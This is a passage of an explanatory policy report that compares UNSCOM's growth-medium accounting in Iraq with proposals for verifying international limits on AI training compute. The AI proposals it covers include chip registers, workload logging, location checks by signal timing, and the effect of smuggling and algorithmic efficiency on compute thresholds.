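The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) lists the group's final week as 7 to 11 December. On the first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

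### Iraq's growth medium

Inspectors have tried to account for a biological weapons programme once, in Iraq, and they partly succeeded by tallying the growth medium used to feed the bacteria.

Bacteria in a tank need growth medium, a mixture of nutrients that laboratories usually buy as a powder. Hospitals also use it to grow samples from patients and identify infections. Iraq said it had never had a biological weapons programme beyond some basic research by ten people. In an April report, UNSCOM (1995) compared this claim with Iraq's purchases. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg of medium a year, but a state purchasing body had imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988 alone. That was nearly two centuries' supply at the hospitals' rate of use, and the manufacturers guaranteed the medium for four or five years.

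Iraq said that the purchasing body had bought the medium on behalf of the health ministry, for hospital laboratories, and that the excessive amount was a one-off mistake. The packaging made this hard to believe, because opened medium spoils quickly and hospitals therefore buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, but these shipments had come in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order also left out the types that hospitals used most. UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes to explain. Iraq claimed that it had sent them to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed every bag and record there after the Gulf War. It produced documents to support this, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

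On 1 July 1995, faced with these figures, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for use as weapons, but still denied having put them into weapons. In August the general who had run the programmes, Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then acknowledged filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. It had made much of the agent at Al Hakam, a plant it had described as an animal feed factory. Inspectors had suspected Al Hakam for years because of its air filters, layout and secrecy, but the building and its tanks could not establish whether it made agents for weapons. The purchases of growth medium were much stronger evidence, because Iraq had no legitimate activity large enough to account for them.

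The accounting was good enough to expose a lie but not to measure the programme. After more than three further years of inspections, UNSCOM (1999) concluded that it could not establish a material balance for growth medium. In the terms used for plutonium, it had a fair figure for receipts and almost nothing reliable for the rest:

- Iraq had understated its imports by at least 600 kg, and no records showed how much it had bought locally.
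- Its figure for consumption was a calculation from the amount of agent it said it had made, a figure that itself had little documentary support.
- It said that thieves had taken or damaged medium stored at a school during the war. UNSCOM thought this was probably untrue, and that Iraq had worked out the size of the loss to make the account balance.
- Some of the drums that inspectors destroyed in 1996 were open or wrongly labelled, so even the closing stock was uncertain.

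UNSCOM wrote that the amount imported was the "only fixed point" in the equation. Its minimum estimates for four types of medium add up to about 2.2 tonnes missing, enough to make agent in quantities comparable to what Iraq had declared. (Totals differ between accounts. A summary of the inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack's recollections, The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, puts the imports at 42 tonnes and the gap at 20.)

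Searchers found no stocks of biological weapons in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Before the war, many people had taken the missing medium as a sign that Iraq still had such weapons, and American officials had used UNSCOM's estimates of undeclared anthrax to argue for invading. Inspectors had correctly exposed the programme in 1995 by accounting for growth medium, but they could not use the same method to confirm that the programme had ended. A nuclear material balance can also mislead, as it did at Tokai when powder stuck inside the boxes, but the operator there could eventually clean out the boxes and measure what was left. Inspectors cannot measure growth medium once bacteria have consumed it and someone has poured the culture away.

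### Would it work in another country?

Iraq was an unusually easy place to inspect for biological weapons. It had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the Security Council had given inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time. Even so, for four years Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme. In the six months to October 1995, inspectors made more than 150 inspections or visits under the biological monitoring programme, over 20 of them to Al Hakam. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, thought such powers were unlikely to be a model for future inspections, as it wrote in *Observations and Lessons Learned*.

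Iraq also bought its growth medium abroad, so inspectors could check its account against information from outside the country. They confirmed the four largest orders even though Iraq supplied no paperwork. Inspectors lose this check if a state makes its own medium. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to research and produce medium at home, but it had no direct evidence that Iraq used any of it to make anthrax.

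The most important condition was probably Iraq's small legitimate demand. The 17 tonnes of growth medium that Iraq could not explain stood out because its hospitals needed only a fifth of a tonne a year. Suppose a country's drug and food companies used 5,000 tonnes, and its accounts were as accurate as the IAEA expects at a plutonium reprocessing plant, with a standard error of 1 per cent. The error would be 50 tonnes, about three times Iraq's unexplained amount. In the United States, China or Germany, a programme the size of Iraq's would be too small to detect this way. Growth medium might still be worth tracking in countries with little biotechnology, where a large order is hard to justify, but the treaty could not rely on this method generally because it would fail in the countries best able to make weapons.

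Intrusive inspection may be the part of the Iraqi experience most worth copying. Kraatz-Wadsack, who helped to run the biological monitoring, credited its success mostly to unannounced visits by knowledgeable inspectors who lived in the country. Nobody has found evidence that Iraq did forbidden biological work while that system operated, from 1995 to 1998. The inspections may not fully explain this, since Iraq had other reasons to stop, but UNMOVIC reported that Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis described them as a deterrent.

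### How much of the failure was biological?

UNSCOM also counted Iraq's missiles, against the same obstruction, which allows a rough comparison. It accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. The supplier provided serial numbers, and when Iraq secretly destroyed 85 of the missiles, inspectors dug up the wreckage and identified engines from 83. But they could not verify any balance for growth medium or the agents made with it. Iraq guarded its biological programme more closely, so the comparison is imperfect, but the politics were broadly the same, and most of the difference seems to come from what the inspectors were trying to count.

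Chemical weapons suggest how much politics can affect verification. Chemical plants are also dual-use, and many ingredients of nerve agents have civilian uses. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has an inspectorate and routine inspections of industry. Nikita Smidovich, a former UNSCOM inspector quoted by Revill and colleagues, thought the United States could accept that treaty partly because the chemical industry felt some "historical guilt" and went along with it. The biotechnology industry felt none and never accepted intrusive inspections. Chemicals are easier to inspect because they do not multiply, but the contrast between the two treaties makes it hard to attribute the BWC's lack of an inspectorate to biology alone.

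Biology explains why there is no biological equivalent of the significant quantity, and no likely concession by Washington or Tehran would have produced one. The treaty also lacks the weaker measures that VEREX thought useful, such as checked declarations, visits and a standing way to investigate suspicions, but more because of commercial secrecy, biodefence and export controls than because of biology. Mahley was right that these measures would not reliably catch a determined cheat, but governments have kept nuclear safeguards even though the IAEA cannot reliably detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium at a large reprocessing plant.

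The physical and political obstacles also made each other worse. UNSCOM found that it had to monitor biology more broadly than any other field, because there was no single material to follow and inspectors had to examine research, equipment, supplies and staff. Broader inspections expose more trade secrets and biodefence work, which gives governments and companies more reason to keep inspectors out. Vaynman and Volpe have developed this trade-off into a general theory of arms control. In 2022, 50 years after the BWC opened for signature, its support unit had three staff members.

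## Can AI chips and training runs be counted like nuclear material?

UNSCOM could account for nearly all of Iraq's imported missiles because they were large objects with serial numbers. It could not do the same for growth medium, partly because Iraq had used so much of it up. Inspectors can count AI chips as they counted missiles, because chips also have serial numbers, but a training run leaves no material to measure. Unless someone kept a trustworthy record at the time, an inspector who arrives a month later cannot tell from the chip whether it trained a forbidden model or sat idle.

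This makes no difference to a cap on the number of chips, but it is a serious difficulty for a compute threshold.

### What a large run needs

The compute in a training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Engineers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the chips do about two operations per weight to calculate the model's output, and about four more to work out how to adjust that weight. This gives a standard approximation:

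training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For a model with 200 billion weights and 50 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 17,400 chips. The formula suits training on a fixed body of text. Newer models also learn from their own attempts at tasks, and the formula leaves out the extra compute needed to generate those attempts.

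A cluster of this size would also draw about 24 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes, if each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. That is hard to hide completely, but many factories and ordinary data centres use as much, so inspectors could not identify a training cluster from high power use alone.

The concentrated supply chain also supports the case for counting compute. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and TSMC dominates their manufacture. A state that wants 17,400 chips in secret has to divert them from a handful of companies that know how many they made, or build its own chip industry. Gaming chips are a poor substitute in a large training run because they exchange data with one another too slowly.

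### Keeping a register

The simplest nuclear model for counting chips is the fuel assembly, which inspectors count and identify individually. A register of chips would work in the same way:

missing chips = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported or scrapped − closing stock

The answer should be zero, and measurement error can't explain any other result. The register would have to record each chip's type as well as its number, because newer chips are faster. With chips two and a half times as fast, the run in the example would need only about 7,000 of them.

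Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that inspectors checking such a register would look for attempts to deliver advanced chips to undeclared places, attempts to run them there, and tampering with chips at known sites. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states already accept for nuclear safeguards, provided the rules cover only large-scale work in data centres. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so there is a precedent for asking states to disclose their data centres.

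Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, and that each had grown out of a weaker one. He therefore recommended starting with a limited system for AI that governments could quickly extend. Some nuclear failures may have gone undetected, and Iran has since shown that a strong system gives no protection once the state stops applying it. His advice to start early is still sound, because a register begun after millions of chips have changed hands would start from an unreliable inventory.

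*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and groups them by how much cooperation they need. A government on its own can use satellites to look for heat from data centres, estimate electricity use, study customs records and large payments, and encourage insiders to talk. With the other side's permission, inspectors could visit data centres, AI developers and chip factories. Redesigned chips could report where they are or what they are doing.

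The factory visits may be the most valuable of these. In Iraq, the quantity of growth medium imported was the one figure inspectors trusted, because foreign suppliers could confirm it. Inspectors at a chip factory would get the equivalent figure at the source, and there are very few such factories. The methods that need no permission are weaker. Wasil and colleagues thought energy readings could give a rough estimate of FLOP, but perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. They also listed a way to evade each method in this group.

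### Checking what the chips did

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, presents the best-known design for checking what AI chips compute. Shavit assumes an adversary as capable as a government hacking group that will break the rule only if it expects to still appear compliant.

1. From time to time, software built into each chip logs a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the weights did, and it does not reveal them.
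2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intermediate stages.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce the transcript of a permitted run that would have led to those weights.
4. The two sides rerun parts of the transcript on hardware they both trust, and check that the same weights come out.
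5. Countries that make chips track every one, so that nobody can build up a stock and leave it off the list.

Sampling works well because a large run uses so many chips. Suppose a forbidden run used 17,400 of a company's 100,000 chips. Inspectors who read the logs of 16 chips chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one used in the run. In a country with two million chips, they would need to read the logs of about 350 for the same chance. Rerunning a thousandth of the transcript would take 1,000 chips less than two days.

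These numbers are encouraging, but they assume that the logs have not been falsified and that every chip is on the list. Shavit presented the design as a set of open problems, and said that its guarantees would have to be weaker if some of them could not be solved. One problem is to show that no false transcript could lead to the same weights. Another is how to deal with the hundreds of thousands of chips that developers had already bought by 2023. Many of these lacked the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to upgrade or even find them.

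In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification into checking declared work and making sure there is no undeclared work, either at known data centres or on hidden chips. They proposed six "layers" of verification and argued that each could be enough on its own if states built it fully.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
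|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | A state may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters help estimate a site's total compute, and trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
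| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Some of the six layers share weaknesses. Taps and sensors would probably both need small clusters that the two sides have secured together, and a flaw in those clusters could defeat both. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the few people who know about a violation keep quiet. Still, hiding power use from a meter and keeping an engineer from reporting a violation take quite different methods, so the layers are more useful together than any one is alone.

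Baker and colleagues judge that cheats could probably get round the verification layers that rely on hardware until research progresses substantially. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

### A compute balance

Suppose a company declares a site with 100,000 of the chips in the example. In 100 days they can deliver

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

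The company also declares how it used them. By analogy with material unaccounted for, inspectors could calculate

compute unaccounted for = capacity − declared training − declared inference − other declared work − idle capacity

If the declared figures fall 5 per cent short of capacity, about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP is unaccounted for. That could be enough to train an undeclared general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold beyond which the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties.

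The plutonium plant described earlier has a worse case of the same kind of problem. This table compares the two over a full year, using the European threshold as a stand-in for the significant quantity.

| | Plutonium plant | Site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly throughput | 8,000 kg | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Throughput divided by that amount | 1,000 | About 126 |
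| An error of 1 per cent | 80 kg, or ten significant quantities | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.3 thresholds |

A forbidden training run is a much larger share of the site's output than one bomb's worth of plutonium is of the plant's output. Inspectors who closed the balance every 100 days and used the same alarm rule as in the plutonium example could reliably detect a diversion of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the standard error were 1 per cent. If it were 5 per cent, the threshold would rise to about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just low enough to catch the run of 6 × 10²⁵.

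There is no established measurement error for compute, whereas the 1 per cent for plutonium rests on long experience of weighing and sampling. The largest uncertainty is probably the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, which varies with the model, the software and the skill of the engineers. If a company reports that its chips ran at 35 per cent of top speed when they reached 40 per cent, it conceals an eighth of its output. At this site that would be 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the European threshold. Baker and colleagues list predicting that share, and the power use that should go with it, among the unsolved research problems.

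Inference makes computing harder to account for. A site that serves the public runs millions of small jobs at a rate that varies with demand, and repeating a job does not always give exactly the same output. Developers also repeat some calculations for legitimate reasons, such as saving memory, so inspectors need a rule for whether to count the repeats.

Inspectors would have less time to catch a violation than at the plutonium plant. If the whole site switched to forbidden work, it would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and finish the larger run in about 17. Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, so inspectors may eventually find it, but nobody can recover and measure unrecorded computation. The chips' work therefore has to be recorded continuously, though a yearly stocktake might be enough for the chips themselves.

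### What exists in late 2026

Engineers have built some of the parts, mostly for other reasons. Data-centre chips commonly check their own software when they start and protect customers' data from outsiders. Baker and colleagues would build their first layer on these features.

The most advanced tool in use tracks where chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to confirm which chips they have and where they are for American government audits. It covers more than 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also checks some customers' sites in person after delivery. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software judges location from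 server data and communication delays.

The proposed Chip Security Act would go further by requiring companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could "of course" track the chips. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its announcement two weeks later makes the association's position look weak.

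Methods for checking workloads are much less developed. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Chinese and Western researchers concluded in November that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding practical ones will take more research and testing (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). No international agreement yet relies on any of these mechanisms.

Some people think governments could manage without the new hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving inspectors very broad access to AI companies, including their digital records and equipment, and the right to question staff at work. It compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off unseen by air traffic control. The experience of the resident inspectors in Iraq partly supports the proposal, since people who know an industry and work inside it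 notice things that instruments miss. But air traffic controllers watch known runways, and inspectors inside known companies would not see an undeclared data centre.

### The chips already missing

Smuggling gives some idea of how accurate an initial inventory of AI chips would be. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. One estimate suggests that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure appears in Tavenner's (2026) interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* That many chips would be enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers by early 2026 standards.

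If each of those chips matched the one in the example, they would be enough for about 26 simultaneous training runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. Buyers did not put all the chips in one place, so this figure is a measure of the stock, not a forecast of what anyone will train.

The estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers use statistical models to estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected, and Feldgoise stressed that the total depends heavily on whether the undetected share is closer to half or nine-tenths.

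Records of AI chips are poor because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and most of these transactions take place outside the United States. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

In December 2026 senators repeatedly asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting them to China, but he gave no figure (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Megaspeed had reportedly kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list. If the manufacturer cannot or will not say how many chips reached one large customer, an inspector would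 struggle to work out the world's stock from sales records.

Chip smuggling, which opponents of the nuclear comparison often cite as proof that chips are uncontrollable, is weaker evidence about whether an agreement could be verified. Smugglers evade export controls that China's government never accepted, and many of the smuggled chips are presumably in data centres that Beijing could declare if it signed an agreement. Inspectors could then count them like any others. But smuggling does show that other countries could not check whether such a declaration was complete.

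At the example's speed, about 2,900 chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. To rule out a secret run of that size in a country with two million chips, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.15 per cent of them. UNSCOM fell slightly short of that standard with Iraq's missiles, leaving two out of 819 unaccounted for, and it had far fewer objects to trace. A country willing to spend a year on the run would need only 800 chips. A higher threshold makes the task much easier. To rule out a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, inspectors could leave almost 1 per cent of the chips unaccounted for.

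Unlike plutonium, chips go out of date, which is an advantage for verification. A kilogram of plutonium that went missing from the accounts in 1980 is as dangerous now as it was then, but a chip that nobody registered in 2023 is already slow compared with new ones. Shavit therefore expected old, untracked chips to matter less over time. However, better methods reduce the compute needed, so an old chip can do more than before.

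### What a location check can show

A good way to find out where a chip is uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within about 500 km of the server and cannot be in mainland China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, found this method harder to fake than satellite positioning. The method is much less precise, but precise enough for export controls. IAPS suggested combining it with a central register of chips.

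CSET's researchers compared five ways to check where chips are: visits by inspectors, mailing chips in, video inspections, inventory software, and automatic methods such as timing signals. They judged only inspectors' visits and the timing method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, visits never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. The researchers still wanted visits as a supplement, and warned that the timing method has serious limitations.

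Export controls only require checking whether a chip is in the wrong country. Under a treaty between the United States and China, most of the relevant chips would already be in countries allowed to have them, so inspectors would need to know whether a chip was in a declared data centre or in a secret one in the next town. A method with an error of hundreds of kilometres cannot distinguish between the two. Inspectors would have to visit, read serial numbers and perhaps seal the racks, much as the IAEA seals containers. A chip that stops replying is a useful lead, but it may have broken.

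Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in a Singapore server could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary tied to China. The American government has since restricted China's use of advanced chips over the internet through a November rule, which Kurland (2026) discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. McGuire describes the rule as closing a major loophole, since Chinese companies had been able to rent large quantities of chips that they could not legally buy. Nuclear material doesn't pose this problem, because nobody can build a bomb with plutonium held in another country.

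The critics are right that a chip's location is only a small part of what inspectors need, but it would still show if the chip had left the place where its owner declared it. CSET argues that the method produces such leads and makes smuggling more expensive.

### Chinese chips and scattered clusters

A register built from the records of Nvidia and TSMC would miss chips that China makes for itself. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese companies held 41 per cent of China's AI server market in 2025, and that Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 per cent from about 95 per cent in 2022. The US government has allowed some sales to China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, but *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that this did not appear to slow China's effort to develop a full set of domestic alternatives.

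This makes verification harder but not impossible. Chip factories are large and expensive and depend on specialised machines, and inspectors could count their output as they count fuel assemblies leaving a plant. But the inspectors would need China's permission to enter. When foreign companies made nearly all of the chips, outsiders could estimate China's total from records held outside the country, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's imports of growth medium. Each chip made in China weakens that independent check, which may be of little use by the time an agreement exists.

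Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. The chips in a run must repeatedly combine their adjustments to the weights, which is fastest when they sit in one building with very fast connections. Methods that combine the adjustments less often can work over slower links between buildings, usually with some loss of efficiency. Each site is then smaller and draws less power, so satellites and electricity data are less likely to reveal it. Wasil and colleagues named this as an important limit on remote monitoring, and Baker and colleagues group the search for large scattered collections of chips with the search for hidden data centres.

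Scattering chips across many sites does not reduce the number needed, though, so a complete register would still cover them all. More sites also mean more staff who might reveal the work. Scattering mostly helps a cheat who already has unregistered chips, so the quality of the register matters more than the ability to spot large buildings from space.

### Does it matter whether anyone can withhold chips?

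Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz base much of their AI Frontiers commentary on "excludability", or how far those who control a resource can keep others from getting it. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel whose members let other countries have nuclear material for energy but deny it to those seeking weapons. A cartel works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. In their view, uranium and plutonium meet that condition but chips do not, because China may eventually learn to make its own. They add that if freely available models are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have less reason to acquire large stocks of restricted chips.

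Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that better algorithms, poor enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejected the comparison, saying that China can make chips itself. Both have commercial interests in the question, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

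Their dispute is about export controls, which aim to stop a rival from getting chips. Verification aims to find out what the rival has and what it does with it. Kahn and Horowitz make a good case that no group of countries can withhold compute forever, but inspectors might still be able to count it. Under START I, which took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia counted each other's long-range missiles. Neither could have stopped the other from building them, because each had its own factories, designers and supplies. The count worked because the missiles were hard to hide and both governments had agreed to let inspectors in.

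Concentrated supply still helps verification in one way. While one Taiwanese company makes most advanced chips, a secret stock has to start with chips diverted from its customers, and someone outside the cheating state may have a record of the diversion. If China becomes self-sufficient and keeps its factories closed to inspectors, they will know as little about its chips as the IAEA knows about Iran's centrifuges.

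## Is there a dangerous amount of compute, and does it stay the same?

An inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium missing knows roughly what a state could do with it. Nobody knows what a state could do with 10²⁵ missing FLOP, because no theory predicts which dangerous abilities a model will have after a given amount of training. This is why Ankit Panda wrote, in his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, that "fissile material is not compute".

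Panda adds that experience may not show how much compute is dangerous. After the bombing of Hiroshima and the American statement that followed, the world knew that atomic weapons existed. Yet when American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, analysts disagreed about what had caused them, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Panda suspects that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". If so, nobody will be able to identify the first training run that crossed the danger threshold and check how much compute it used.

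Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue in AI Frontiers that a state's first nuclear weapon changes its position immediately, even if the weapon is old and crude, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as its performance improves. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but they see no natural point at which to set a limit.

Agreements often set limits on continuous quantities. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, although nothing in physics makes a 149-kiloton test safe and a 151-kiloton test dangerous. Negotiators could choose a limit for compute in the same way. The more serious difficulty is that the same number of FLOPs produces more capable AI every year, whereas a kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974.

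### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had used that much, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, which implies that the danger of a given amount of compute depends on the data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

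The European Union set the threshold in its AI Act at 10²⁵ FLOP. This was close to outside estimates of the training compute for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model while the law was being negotiated, so the rule covered the strongest models already on sale. Neither government published evidence that danger begins at its figure. Both figures reflect how much compute the leading developers were using in 2023 or would soon use.

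Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that governments fell back on compute because chips are easy to count, and then forgot what they had meant to prevent. They point to Ukraine's forces, which use models with millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. A compute threshold would not cover these models. Gupta and Reddie also think that a threshold is easy to bargain away if it isn't tied to a defined harm. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued sweeping export rules based on compute, and within four months it announced that it would rescind them, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy.

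Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute makes a good first filter because it can be measured before a model exists, correlates with ability, and spares small developers. Tests of the finished model should then determine what happens next. The AI Act roughly follows this design. A developer above 10²⁵ can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

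The reply is convincing for domestic law, where a regulator can examine the model afterwards. It would also suit a treaty that required states to declare large runs and let others test the results. It is much less convincing for a treaty that forbids runs above the line, because nobody would examine the models trained below it, and each side would have to believe that whatever its rival can train there is tolerable. The drone models are a weak objection to such a treaty, since it would have some other purpose. A very strong objection would be a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that could do what the negotiators had feared at 10²⁶.

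### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the reason to expect such a model. Researchers usually express it as a ratio:

efficiency gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs for the same result

In 2012 a program called AlexNet transformed image recognition. By 2019 developers could match its performance with 44 times less training compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. The gains come from better model designs, better training recipes, cleaner data and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

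The standard historical estimate for language models comes from Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, separating the effect of bigger runs from the effect of later methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises their result as a halving of the compute needed for a fixed level of performance every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6 times a year.

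"Performance" here means skill at predicting text, which is not a close measure of the abilities a treaty would be meant to limit. Newer estimates try to measure those abilities more closely by using tests of what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many such tests on one scale. It found yearly gains of 5 times or 4 times, depending on which family of Meta's Llama models was used to estimate the effect of compute alone. The confidence intervals were 2 to 10 and 1 to 10, respectively, where 1 means no progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 6 times a year but uses 3 in its own projection. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports published estimates from 3 to 60.

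Some estimates are much larger, but they mostly measure the price of running a model of fixed ability, which has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the test. Those falls include the effects of cheaper hardware, changes in companies' pricing, and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. After removing the effect of hardware, *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates a fall of 3.22 times a year for open-weight models on a set of hard science questions, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75, which agrees well with the estimates from training.

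### Do small developers gain as much?

By Ho's estimate, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by adding up the effects of individual improvements. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold.

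They then trained models of several sizes and found that one design change accounted for most of the missing gain. Around 2017, developers began to replace an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In small runs, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same result. At a stricter target, which took larger runs, it needed 29 times less, and the gap was still widening. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, all the improvements together gave a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, most of it from the part that grew with scale.

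If they are right, the biggest developers have gained far more from better methods than small ones have. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the example chip used earlier performs in 25 seconds, a decade of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The same series of modern models improves by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

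The experiments were small, with at most 29 million weights in a model, and the figure for 2023 comes from extending a trend line by several powers of ten. The 6.5-fold gap between their total and Ho's remains unexplained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes evidence that methods improve faster at frontier scale, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether they do. Nobody has one reliable rate that applies to every developer, so any single rate written into a treaty would be a guess.

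### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and that needs fall threefold a year. After *t* years the ability takes

compute needed = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

The table converts this into chips, using the earlier example chip with 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Years from now | Compute needed | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
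|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 28,900 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,070 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 119 |
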